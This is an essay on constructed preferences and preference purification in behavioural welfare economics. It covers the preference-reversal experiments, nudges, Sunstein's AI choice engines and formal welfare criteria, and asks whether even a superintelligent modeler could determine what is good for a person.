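# Constructed preferences and the limits of modeling a person's wellbeing

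## What it means for preferences to be constructed

Constructed preferences are preferences that people form while choosing or answering a question, so they depend on how the question is asked. The idea comes from psychology experiments, beginning in the late 1960s, in which people ranked the same two options one way under one method of asking and the opposite way under another. This is a problem for economics, medicine and public policy, where much practice assumes that people have settled wants that an outsider can discover and serve. It is equally a problem for the hope that a superintelligent AI able to predict everything a person would choose could look after that person's good.

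In economics, to prefer x to y is to rank x above y. Theories of rational choice normally require a person's preferences to be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. When preferences meet both conditions, a theorist can assign each option a number, called its utility, so that higher-ranked options get higher numbers. These numbers record only the order of the options and don't measure pleasure.

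Economists cannot observe a person's ranking of options directly, so they mostly infer it from behavior. If someone takes an apple when a pear was also on offer, economists infer that the person prefers the apple, and they call this a revealed preference. They can then measure welfare by counting a person as better off the higher that person ranks the option they get. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden note in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that mainstream economists standardly assume that people's preferences are stable and do not depend on context, and then use the satisfaction of those preferences as their main standard of what is good for people. This approach is attractive because an economist can compare two tax schemes using the taxpayers' own rankings, without needing an opinion about what makes a life go well. However, it requires each taxpayer to have a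 single ranking.

### Two requirements on a ranking

If a person has a single ranking of some options, it should stay the same when the way we ask about the options changes but the options themselves don't. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) splits this requirement into two. Description invariance requires that a preference stay the same when the same options are described differently. Procedure invariance requires that it stay the same whichever method is used to elicit it, such as asking people to choose between two things or to put a price on each. In the same way, the heavier of two stones should come out heavier whether they are compared on a pan balance or weighed one after the other on a sliding scale.

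The first requirement is so basic, according to Tversky and Kahneman in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), that theorists usually build it into decision models without stating it. They rank it as the one assumption of rational choice theory that everybody accepts, then show that people violate it. In a study by McNeil and colleagues, respondents read statistics about two treatments for lung cancer and said which they favored. One group read that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery and that all 100 live through radiation therapy. Another group read that 10 of 100 die during or just after surgery and that none die during radiation. The longer-term figures, which favored surgery at five years, were also given as survivors to one group and deaths to the other. Radiation was favored by 18% of the group given survival figures and 44% of the group given mortality figures.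 Experienced physicians were no less susceptible to this difference in wording than clinic patients.

The wording here is a frame, meaning a feature of how a choice is presented that does not change what people will get. The evidence against procedure invariance is harder to dismiss than this result, because the researchers spent years trying to explain that evidence away. The framing result might be due to the difficulty of medical statistics or to careless reading.

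### The casino bets

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had noticed that people choosing between gambles attended mostly to the chances of winning, while people pricing gambles attended mostly to the sums of money. So it ought to be possible to build a pair of bets such that a person would choose one and put a higher price on the other. They first did this with students, and then on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, in a study that they published in 1973. A typical pair looked like this, with each chip worth 25 cents:

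| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
| $ bet | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

The averages are identical, so a player who cared only about the average would have no reason to favor either bet. Each player first chose the bet they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but set the higher selling price on the $ bet about 88% of the time. Slovic reports that 87% of the players who had chosen the P bet then asked more for the $ bet.

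Lichtenstein and Slovic's first report, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), gives good reasons to doubt that indifference or inattention explains these reversals. In their opening experiment, 173 students chose between bets in six such pairs and marked how strongly they felt about each choice. Their preferences averaged close to "strong", and were as strong where they later reversed themselves as where they did not. The mismatches also ran mostly in one direction. Students chose the P bet but priced the $ bet higher in about 42% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3%. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that, for data like theirs, unreliability alone should have made the two mismatches equally common. They also ran a version in which 14 students played for real winnings on a roulette wheel, with lengthy coaching in how to name an honest price.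 Eleven still reversed at least some of the time.

They then sat down with 11 of these students and tried to talk them out of it. Their best argument was the money pump, a series of trades in which each step follows from what the person has said they want, and which leaves them poorer and back where they began. In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic kept of one interview, a student had chosen the P bet every time, and had priced it at 400 points and the $ bet at 550. Lichtenstein took him through the trades:

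1. He buys the $ bet from her for 550 points, which is what he says it is worth.
2. He swaps it for the P bet, which he says he would rather play.
3. He sells her the P bet for 401 points, one more than his own price.

The student now holds no bet and is 149 points down, and she can start again. He understood this and laughed at it, but still could not see what to change. He said that cutting his price for the $ bet to 399 would make him look rational, but 399 was not what the bet was worth to him, and he would be no happier playing it. Of the 11 students, six revised an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about the money pump. Two refused to revise anything and insisted that their answers showed their true feelings.

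The money pump is a standard argument that preferences ought to be transitive. It shows that this student could not safely act on all his answers at once, but not which answer he should drop.

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments that they openly designed to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics. They listed thirteen objections and possible artifacts, including that participants might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They paid real incentives, let people say they were indifferent, controlled for task order and changes in wealth, and had economists run the sessions. The reversals persisted, and others replicated them. Experimenters eliminated them only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

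### Where the reversals come from

A reversal can arise in two ways, and the difference matters for anyone who hopes to find a ranking underneath. Write H for the bet with the high chance of winning and L for the long shot, and C(H) and C(L) for the cash prices a person puts on them. A reversal is then the combination

H ≻ L and C(L) > C(H),

where ≻ means "is preferred to". If procedure invariance holds, the person is indifferent (~) between each bet and its price, and since everyone prefers more money to less, the answers join into a circle:

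C(H) ~ H ≻ L ~ C(L) ≻ C(H).

So either the preferences really do run in a circle, which is intransitivity, or the prices do not measure what the choices measure.

In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to distinguish intransitive preferences from failures of procedure invariance. They added a sum of cash, X, that lay between the person's prices for the two bets, and had people choose between X and each bet. Someone who prefers H to L, L to X and X to H has intransitive preferences. Someone who priced L above X but chooses X over L has overpriced L, judged by their own choices. Similarly, someone who priced H below X but chooses H over X has underpriced H. People reversed at the usual rate, between 40 and 50%. Of these reversals, 10% were intransitive and the other 90% came from failures of procedure invariance. Overpricing L alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of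 all reversals.

Grether and Plott had feared that even the simplest choices follow no principle of optimization. The 1990 result is less drastic, but I don't think it should comfort welfare economists.

A person may rank options consistently when choosing and just as consistently when pricing, yet the two rankings may disagree. Slovic warns that the word "overpricing" refers only to the direction of the gap and does not imply that choices show the true preference.

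Preference reversals occur partly because people give more weight to information that matches the form of the answer. A price is a sum of money, so someone pricing a bet starts from the sum they could win and adjusts downward, usually not far enough. When experimenters replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to the local movie theaters, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without risk. When participants were offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

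Choosing biases people toward the option that is better on whichever attribute seems most important, perhaps because that attribute makes a good reason. In one problem about highway safety, 67% of respondents chose the program that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two programs equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the program that saved more lives. A government that wanted to follow public preferences on road safety would therefore pick a different program depending on which survey it used.

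### The coffee mugs

Valuing a mug is simpler than valuing a bet, where people's answers may only show that they are bad at gambles. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) randomly divided 77 students into three groups. Sellers received a coffee mug and said whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices up to $9.25. Choosers had no mug and said at each price whether they would rather have a mug or the cash. Buyers said whether they would pay each price with their own money. The median value was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers.

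Sellers and choosers faced the same choice between going home with a mug and going home with money, except that sellers already owned the mug. Choosers valued the mug at close to what buyers did, which suggests that the gap between sellers' and buyers' valuations came mostly from sellers' reluctance to give up the mug and had little to do with buyers' reluctance to spend money.

The experiment supports the claim that there is no good reason for the difference between the two figures, but it doesn't show that the sellers were wrong, even though a few minutes of ownership seems a poor reason to double the value of a mug. Infante and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, and even what "correct" would mean here. They contrast the mug with energy tariffs. If two suppliers sell the same electricity and a household picks the more expensive one, almost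 anyone would call that a mistake, because price gives an independent ranking to check the choice against. There is no such ranking for the mug. Economists who attempt "preference purification", which means reconstructing what people would prefer without their errors, need some other way to tell which figure is the error.

### Three umpires

Tversky and Thaler used an old joke about three baseball umpires, who rule on each pitch, to distinguish three theories of value, and Slovic opens with the same joke. The first umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them. He represents the theory that values exist, as body temperature does, and that people report them as well as they can, perhaps with bias. The second says he calls them as they are, which represents the theory that people simply know their values, as they know the multiplication table. The third says the pitches "ain't nothing" until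 he calls them, which represents the theory that people commonly form their values while answering questions about them.

Tversky and Thaler thought the research fitted the third umpire best. It counts strongly against the second, since people who knew their values like their times tables would not misstate them by half when asked to sell. The evidence against the first is weaker. A reversal by itself is compatible with a real value that one or both methods measure badly, just as two thermometers can disagree about a patient's temperature. The third umpire's view is better supported because nobody has found a more accurate way to measure what the mug is worth to someone, and because people like the student with his 550 points can look at the conflict, understand it and still find that they have no existing answer. Slovic applies the claim only to options that are important, complex and perhaps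 unfamiliar, such as careers, surgery or the value of a wetland, so it does not cover many everyday wants.

### Constructed and endogenous preferences

Constructed preferences are easy to confuse with endogenous ones, which institutions, experiences or systems shape over time and which people then use to judge those same institutions or systems. The economist Samuel Bowles argued in a 1998 survey, *Endogenous Preferences*, that markets and other economic institutions influence the values and tastes of the people who live under them, as well as determining who gets what.

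A commuter who grew up in a city built around the car may want a car however the question is worded, and may choose and price it consistently for forty years. Her preference passes both invariance tests, so nothing suggests that she made it up on the spot. But a planner can't simply cite it as evidence that the city was well designed, because the city helped to produce it. An endogenous preference like hers is much harder to detect than a constructed one, because someone has to find out what she would have wanted after a different life, rather than just ask her in two ways. A preference can also be both endogenous and constructed, since upbringing may determine which frames affect a person.

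### What omniscience would and would not supply

Long before these experiments, Immanuel Kant doubted that people could know what would make them happy. He wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (4:418) that everyone wants happiness, yet no one can say definitely and consistently what they want. Someone who wishes for riches may bring envy and worry on themselves. Someone who wishes for knowledge may only see more clearly the evils they cannot avoid, and a long life may turn out to be a long misery. Kant concluded that a person would need omniscience to be certain of what would make them truly happy.

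A welfare modeler is an agent, human or artificial, that predicts a person's choices and reactions and acts for that person's good. A good enough modeler would answer much of Kant's worry, because it would know whether the riches would bring envy and whether the long life would be miserable. But Kant's complaint that people cannot say *consistently* what they want raises a different worry, which better forecasts would not resolve. A modeler could predict that the student would choose the P bet, price the $ bet at 550 points, lose 149 points to Lichtenstein and then reject every repair she suggested. Even if it knew everything about his behavior, it might still be unable to tell which bet he values more, because there might be no fact about which one he does.

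Is there a fact about what is good for a person whose answers conflict in this way? If there is, can a modeler infer it, given that every answer it observes or predicts is elicited by some method and in some frame? Even a modeler that had inferred it would still have to describe options to the person and ask them questions. Can anyone who does this serve a person's preferences without changing them? Slovic reports the philosopher MacLean's argument that a doctor who explains treatments to a patient is already helping to construct what the patient wants.

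## The view that true preferences lie beneath biased choices

Perhaps there is a fact about what is good for people even when their answers conflict, because some of those answers are mistakes. On this view, people have a consistent ranking of their options, but lapses of attention, knowledge, reasoning or willpower keep their choices from reflecting it. A welfare modeler should then recover that ranking, a process called preference purification, and try to satisfy the preferences it contains. Infante and colleagues find this approach in the work of many prominent behavioral economists.

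The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the view famous in their book *Nudge* (2008). A nudge is a change in choice architecture (the arrangement of options, defaults and information within which people choose) that steers people while leaving every option open. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". They hold that people often make bad decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein compares a nudge to a GPS device, which can find a better route than the driver would but leaves the choice of destination to the driver. He accepts that nudging is paternalistic about means, though not about ends, and says that the "as judged by themselves" standard is meant to limit what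 a paternalist may do.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends purifying preferences as a way to measure welfare. In his view, getting what you prefer is not what makes your life go well, since you may prefer something because of a false belief or because you are putting someone else first. But people usually know a good deal about their own interests, so their preferences are evidence of what is good for them. Economists who want to use that evidence should first remove the effects of overconfidence, inertia, addiction and other known flaws. Hausman is much less keen on governments using nudges to steer people toward their purified preferences, because he thinks nudges can reduce people's control over their own evaluations.

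Preferences can be purified by calculation. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a method in 2001 for cases such as a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but inconsistently. The doctor first fits the answers to cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model in which people respond to a distorted version w(p) of each probability p and give extra weight to losses. The doctor then replaces w(p) with p, removes the extra weight on losses and picks the treatment that the corrected model ranks highest.

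### The cafeteria

Sunstein and Thaler's best-known example, from a 2003 paper, is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The director, who knows this, could arrange the food to do her customers the most good, or she could try to give them what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler argue that the second plan makes no sense, because the customers have no firm preference before she arranges the counter. They conclude that paternalism is unavoidable and that a well-meaning director should do what she thinks is best for her customers.

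It is hard to dispute that options must be arranged somehow, and that the arrangement will influence what people choose. An AI assistant that suggests three restaurants has to put one of them first. But this doesn't make paternalism unavoidable, because a cafeteria director could arrange the food by price or by drawing lots, without any opinion about what is good for her customers.

The cafeteria example is also in tension with the test of people's own judgment. The argument for steering customers starts from the fact that their choices change with the display, but the test works only if each customer has a judgment that stays the same, which the director can consult. Infante and colleagues point out that Sunstein and Thaler assume such judgments exist and never defend the assumption.

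### Sunstein's three kinds of case

Sunstein grants that "as judged by themselves" is ambiguous, because a nudge can change people's judgment. He therefore sorts nudges by what people wanted beforehand.

Many people have a clear preference before they are nudged. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication, but he sometimes forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Meredith wants to lose weight, and the calorie labels in restaurants tell her which dishes would help. These nudges pass the test because Luke and Meredith could say what they wanted before the nudge and would say the same afterward.

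Other people have a self-control problem and know it. Sunstein gives the example of Ted, who smokes, wishes he had never started, and quits after the government puts graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packs. Sunstein describes Ted as both a planner who wants to quit and a doer who wants a cigarette, and the pictures help the planner. The economist Robert Sugden, one of Infante's coauthors, agrees that such nudges pass the test but doubts that many people see themselves as Ted does. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had some issue of self-control. However, his question invited agreement, because it first told them that many people believe they have such an issue and then listed overeating, smoking, drinking and not saving enough. Even if the answers were sincere, a policymaker could not tell from them which of a person's meals or drinks were lapses.

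Hard cases arise when the nudge itself creates the preference. A default rule puts Mary in a Bronze health plan, which is cheap but covers less and has a high deductible, the amount she must pay before the insurer pays anything. She prefers Bronze and has no interest in switching. If the default were instead a Gold plan, which costs more and covers more, she would prefer Gold and have no interest in switching. Mary is better off as judged by herself in either case, so both defaults pass the test, and it cannot help anyone choose between them. Asking her in advance would not help either, because she had no preference yet.

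Sunstein concedes that "there is no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis" in choosing between Mary's two worlds. Someone has to judge directly which plan would be better for her, perhaps by looking at her health, her savings and how badly a large bill would frighten her. He also suggests finding out what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. But those people also choose within some choice architecture, and Mary may not be like them.

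This concedes a lot, because the view promised that a planner could serve people by their own standards, and Mary's standards don't settle which default to choose. Sunstein says the test still rules out some defaults, since a Gold default would fail if Mary came to hate the Gold plan. That is true, but the test protects people less as the planner gets better at changing what they like. Sunstein sees this danger and quotes the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero has come to love Big Brother. A superintelligent modeler that could make people content with almost anything could pass the test with almost any outcome.

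Mary's contentment may also be less stable than Sunstein supposes. His other example is Thomas, who is unsure about an operation and agrees with whatever his doctor advises and emphasizes. In the blog post *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Sugden replies that Thomas might read a medical website with the opposite emphasis just before the operation and wish he had decided differently. Approval produced by one frame can be removed by another, so a planner who asks whether Thomas is better off by his own judgment has to specify when to ask him.

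### Choice engines

Sunstein has more recently applied these ideas to AI. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) proposes "choice engines", AI systems that would help consumers overcome poor information and behavioral biases while leaving them free to choose. He is particularly interested in internalities, the costs that people impose on their future selves. He published the paper in 2025 and returned to the proposal in *Liberal AI* (2026), where he argues that such systems could respect people's autonomy and dignity.

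Choice engines seem well suited to people with clear prior preferences. If a shopper wants the refrigerator that will cost the least over ten years, the engine can do calculations that the shopper would never bother to do.

Self-control is a harder case. According to The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change*, one of the biases Sunstein has in mind is that some people would rather have $10 today than $20 in a month. If someone regards this as a weakness, as Ted regards his smoking, an engine can help them resist it. If they don't, steering them away from it means giving their later self's complaint more weight than their present self's wish. Predictions alone cannot justify that choice. It requires a normative assumption, which is a premise about what counts as an error or as a person's good that observed behavior cannot supply.

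Even a choice engine that predicted Mary perfectly would do no better with her than a human planner. It would forecast that she would be happy with whichever plan it made the default, Bronze or Gold. Sunstein insists on a high degree of freedom of choice, but Mary never uses hers, and she has no prior preference that a personalized system could fit. The engine could still rank the plans by the medical bills and worries it forecast for her under each, but it would then be applying a theory of welfare that its designers had chosen for her.

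Sunstein warns that self-interested companies might use choice engines to exploit people, and that the engines might themselves be biased. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critique of his latest paper, raises a worry about even an unbiased engine that doesn't exploit anyone. Such an engine might be right so often that overriding it would start to feel like pride, and so convenient that people would stop wanting to override it. People like Meredith, who now know what they want, might then become more like Mary.

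### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *On the Econ within*, attack the assumption that there is a consistent preference to recover. They argue that purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent, which they call the inner rational agent, trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. They mean that purification relies on a hidden capacity in each person to form judgments that no longer vary with context once the errors are gone, not that anyone believes people literally contain such an agent. They find no psychological basis for this capacity.

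In a field experiment, Read and van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack that would arrive a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. Psychologists can easily explain this difference by the fact that hungry people pay more attention to whatever would satisfy hunger and imagine future hunger more vividly. Calling one way of distributing attention correct and the other mistaken would not improve the explanation. So someone who says that the workers "really" wanted apples is adding a judgment that is not part of the psychological explanation.

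Infante and colleagues doubt that the inner rational agent can be found in the popular distinction between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and reflective. They argue that the reflective processes evolved later, as an addition to the automatic ones, and seem mainly to help when the automatic ones get into difficulty. They see no reason to expect such an addition to produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

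The doctor's calculation has a similar problem. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, forbids this combination, which economists call the Allais paradox. Prospect theory allows it if the gap on the left here is sufficiently larger than the gap on the right:

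w(1.00) − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10).

The step from 99% to certainty feels bigger than the step from 10% to 11%. Setting w(p) equal to p removes the paradox, but it treats the chooser as having misjudged the probabilities. It is hard to find such a false belief, because the experimenter has just told the chooser the probabilities, and a chooser asked for the chance of winning nothing in the first gamble would surely say 1%.

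Infante and colleagues accept that the doctor may use the calculation to choose a treatment, as long as the doctor doesn't claim that it reveals preferences the patient already had. Someone has to choose, and the patient's answers are inconsistent, so the doctor may adjust them to fit a usable model. Economists do much the same when they map unemployment and have to assign one address to a worker with two homes.

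### SuperReasoner

Thaler and Sunstein point out that ordinary people don't have Einstein's mind, the memory of IBM's Big Blue or Gandhi's willpower. Infante and colleagues imagine a man who has all three and knows everything in every publication and database. They call him SuperReasoner, and he is otherwise exactly like an ordinary man named Joe. At the cafeteria, Joe chooses cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently, and either way he would pay a little extra for his choice. If SuperReasoner's choices reveal Joe's true preferences, the cafeteria's director needs to know whether SuperReasoner would ignore the display.

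SuperReasoner would certainly ignore the display if good reasoning always determined which option to choose. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he still has to weigh one against the other, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that there is a uniquely correct way to do this. Suppose there is no uniquely correct way for him to do it in this case. He knows that being at the front doesn't make a cake more valuable, so he doesn't judge the cake better when it is there. But he shares Joe's feelings, which incline him toward whatever is at the front. He breaks no principle of sound reasoning if he follows that inclination, so his choices can depend on the display just as Joe's do.

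A defender of purification might insist that a fully rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, and it is hard to see how his invention could be what Joe wanted all along. Avoiding a money pump does not require such a ranking. Someone who refuses every exchange, whatever she starts with, has no consistent ranking of the options, but she cannot lose money through a series of trades.

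SuperReasoner has much the same advantages as a superintelligent modeler. If Infante and colleagues are right, a modeler that worked out what Joe would choose with unlimited knowledge and willpower might learn only that he would still take what is in front of him. Their argument assumes that reasons sometimes fail to settle a choice, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Reasons do settle Luke's case, because with the same improvements he would remember his pills.

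### Purification without an inner agent

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, replied that purification needs no inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can conclude from these ordinary facts that Joe would prefer the fruit if he were free of his flaws. This conclusion relies on what matters most to the actual Joe, who can confirm or dispute our account of him.

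Infante and colleagues respond by adding detail to Joe's case. He cares about his health and his looks, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can stick too rigidly to past resolutions. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. In the cafeteria he weighs these concerns differently, and he would regret having to eat the fruit if he found he had brought too little money for cake. Hausman's conclusion requires treating Joe's judgment at the mirror as his true preference in both places. We could ask Joe which judgment reflects his true self, but his answer might depend on where we asked him. Hausman's method still works for someone who regrets the cake even while buying it, but it is harder to apply to people who are of two minds, as many are about food, money and work.

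In his response to the inner rational agent, Sunstein describes Gretchen, who eats high-calorie meals in her employer's cafeteria, knows they are high in calories and likes them a lot. When her employer makes the salads and fruit most visible, she chooses those instead and likes them a lot too. Sunstein stipulates that she has no behavioral bias. Someone like her may simply be busy and take the first item she sees because the decision isn't worth her time. He therefore accepts that someone who makes no errors can still respond to the display, which is most of what the SuperReasoner example was meant to show. His defense is that in many standard cases a nudge affects only people who are biased or uninformed. That may well be true of calorie labels, but someone would have to check it for each nudge, and it doesn't cover Gretchen, who is neither biased nor uninformed and, as far as she is concerned,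 has a good life on either diet.

Other defenders of purification define purified preferences by coherence alone. On this view, a person's purified preferences are the ones she would have if her beliefs, intentions and preferences were as coherent as rationality requires, but otherwise differed as little as possible from those she has now. Philosophers call this coherence structural rationality. Suppose a woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires her to choose fruit over cake, and intends to take the cake anyway. We can make her coherent by changing the last intention from cake to fruit, without claiming anything about hidden parts of her mind.

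She would become just as coherent if she kept the cake and gave up her aim of staying healthy. Each change revises a single attitude, so neither obviously leaves her closer to how she started. A defender can choose between them by pointing out that health is generally good for people. This is reasonable if purified preferences are only evidence about welfare, as Hausman thinks, but it relies on something other than her preferences.

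Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that this difficulty is general. Imagine that you are comparing three flats and that you prefer whichever one wins on more counts:

| | Size | Commute | Distance to nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium |

Suppose you prefer home D to C for its size and commute, E to D for its size and access to nature, and C to E for its commute and access to nature. Thoma is willing to grant that you ought to break this circle, since a clever estate agent could use it as a money pump, charging you for each switch. But the theory of rational choice doesn't determine where to break it, and your wishes about space, commuting and nature may be too vague to determine it either. It is a fallacy to reason that, because you ought to have a precise ranking, you must already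 have one by which to measure your welfare. Until you settle on a ranking, what is good for you by your own standards may be indeterminate within some range. Lichtenstein's student seems to have been in this position.

Thoma's argument especially undermines the hope for a superintelligent modeler, because it would hold even if we knew everything about the person's present attitudes. It also explains why purifiers so often find that people want what is good for them. When someone's wishes could settle on either a healthy snack or a sugary one, an analyst who insists on a single answer has to choose, and tends to choose the healthy one. Thoma doesn't rule this out, but thinks analysts who do it should admit that they are adding their own values.

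Another response is to accept that true preferences sometimes depend on context and still use them as the standard. Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, argues that economists must then find out why each context-dependent choice was made, because the reason determines whether anyone may correct it. If Joe takes the cake because a pillar hides the fruit, a director who moves the fruit is helping him, but if he takes it because he is content to let the display decide, there is nothing to correct. This approach seems sensible, and a modeler that understood exactly what caused each choice would be good at it, but it would still need a normative assumption about which causes make a choice a mistake.

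### The impossibility result

The economists Guilhem Lecouteux and Ivan Mitrouchev have tried to state the conflict formally. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, presented it as an impossibility result, and their later paper *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (2023) sets out the axioms and proofs. They define a context, γ, by features that influence a choice but have no bearing on how good the options are. Write x C_γ y when a person chooses x over y in context γ, and x ≻_γ y when x is better for that person than y in context γ. There are four axioms:

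| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Normative individualism | x ≻_γ y only if the person chooses x over y in at least one context; and x ≻_γ y whenever the person chooses x over y in every context |
| Choice context-independence | C_γ is the same in every context |
| Normative context-independence | ≻_γ is the same in every context |
| Consumer sovereignty | ≻_γ matches C_γ in each context |

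The axioms are consistent with one another as long as people's choices do not vary with context. Someone who chooses x over y in one context then chooses it in all of them, so normative individualism implies that x is better in all of them, and the last two axioms follow. Economists using standard welfare economics therefore never had to decide whether they were respecting people's choices or satisfying a stable preference behind them.

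Mary forces the decision. Let b be the context in which Bronze is the default and g the context in which Gold is. She chooses Bronze in b and Gold in g, so consumer sovereignty gives

Bronze ≻_b Gold and Gold ≻_g Bronze,

which normative context-independence forbids. Anyone who wants a single measure of Mary's welfare has to give up consumer sovereignty and hold that she is mistaken in one of her two worlds. Normative individualism can't tell them which, because she chooses each plan in one context and neither plan in both.

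"Impossibility" is a strong word for this, because the axioms that purification keeps allow Mary to have a single ranking. She could rank Bronze above Gold in both contexts, or Gold above Bronze in both, so the purifier needs another premise to choose between the two rankings. In their own summary of the 2022 paper, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev claim only that a general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent ones "might be impossible".

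Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also compare the problem to an election in which each context is a voter. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method of combining voters' rankings into one consistent ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- It ranks x above y if every voter does.
- It ranks any two options using only the voters' rankings of those two.
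- It has no dictator, meaning a voter whose ranking always prevails.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest, but do not prove, that combining one person's choices across contexts raises similar problems. Purification violates the last condition because it lets the choice made in a supposedly bias-free context overrule all the others.

Letting one self dictate to the others is less objectionable than letting one voter dictate an election, since most of us would happily let our sober selves overrule our drunk ones. But Mary is sober in both worlds and makes no mistake in either. To purify her preference, a modeler would have to identify one default as neutral, and even a complete account of how defaults affect her would not settle which one that is.

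## The view that choices still fix a partial ranking of what is good for a person

If Mary's choices don't show which default is neutral, a planner could stop looking for one. Her choices between Bronze and Gold conflict, but many of her other choices may be consistent. Suppose the insurer also sells a Tin plan that costs as much as Gold and covers less than Bronze, and Mary turns it down whenever Bronze or Gold is available, even when Tin is the default. The planner can then conclude that Tin is worse for her than either Bronze or Gold, and leave open how those two compare.

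In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel build a formal theory on this idea. They drop the usual assumption that choices matter because they reveal preferences. They hold that choices can guide a planner "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". So they don't have to assume an inner rational agent, or explain why some of a person's choices conflict before using the ones that don't.

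### Options and frames

Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options open to the person, given the information they have. They call d an ancillary condition, meaning a feature of the situation that may influence the choice but that a planner would ignore when judging the outcome. Ancillary conditions include frames and the time at which someone chooses.

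Someone has to decide which circumstances belong to an option and which belong to its frame. If every circumstance counted as part of the option, a mug its owner is holding and a mug on the table in front of a chooser would be two different goods. No two choices would ever conflict, but a planner could learn nothing from one choice about any other. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if the planner chose on the person's behalf. A red car is still red when someone else picks it, so its color belongs to the option. Mary chose with Bronze already ticked, which does not carry over to a planner's decision, so it belongs to the frame. By this test, the workers' hunger while they chose next week's snack is part of the frame, and their hunger when they ate it is part of the option.

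The test is sensible, but it doesn't settle some cases, such as the mug. Losing something you own may be unpleasant no matter who decides it. If so, the seller and the chooser faced different options, and their valuations didn't conflict. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will classify such cases differently, and claim only that their theory works with whichever classification an analyst chooses.

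### The unambiguous choice relation

Write C(X, d) for the options that a person is willing to choose from X in frame d. The unambiguous choice relation, P\*, is then:

x P\* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) that includes both x and y.

Option x beats option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. She doesn't have to choose x, since she may prefer a third option to both.

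The relation has no cycles, given two weak assumptions. The person must always choose something, and the situations that count must include every finite set of options in at least one frame. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. If she is offered all three, a rules out b, b rules out c, and c rules out a, so she can choose nothing, which contradicts the first assumption. The same argument works for a cycle of any length. A planner who makes only the changes that P\* supports therefore cannot be money-pumped, however inconsistent the person is.

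Without the assumption about sets of options, P\* could form a cycle. Thoma's flat-hunter prefers flat D to C, E to D, and C to E, and if an analyst knew only these three choices, P\* would rank the flats in a circle. But if she would take D when all three were available, she would have chosen D over E in one case and E over D in another. P\* would then rank neither above the other, which breaks the cycle. D still ranks above C, and C above E. P\* is not transitive, because D doesn't rank above E, but every finite set still has at least one option that no other option in the set ranks above.

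Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P\* ranks as many pairs of options as any criterion can without overruling a choice. A criterion overrules a choice if it ranks some available option above the one the person chose. By definition, P\* never does this. Suppose that another criterion ranks x above y and P\* does not. Then the person must have chosen y in some situation where x was available, since otherwise P\* would rank x above y. The other criterion overrules that choice, so anyone who uses it must hold that the person chose badly at least once.

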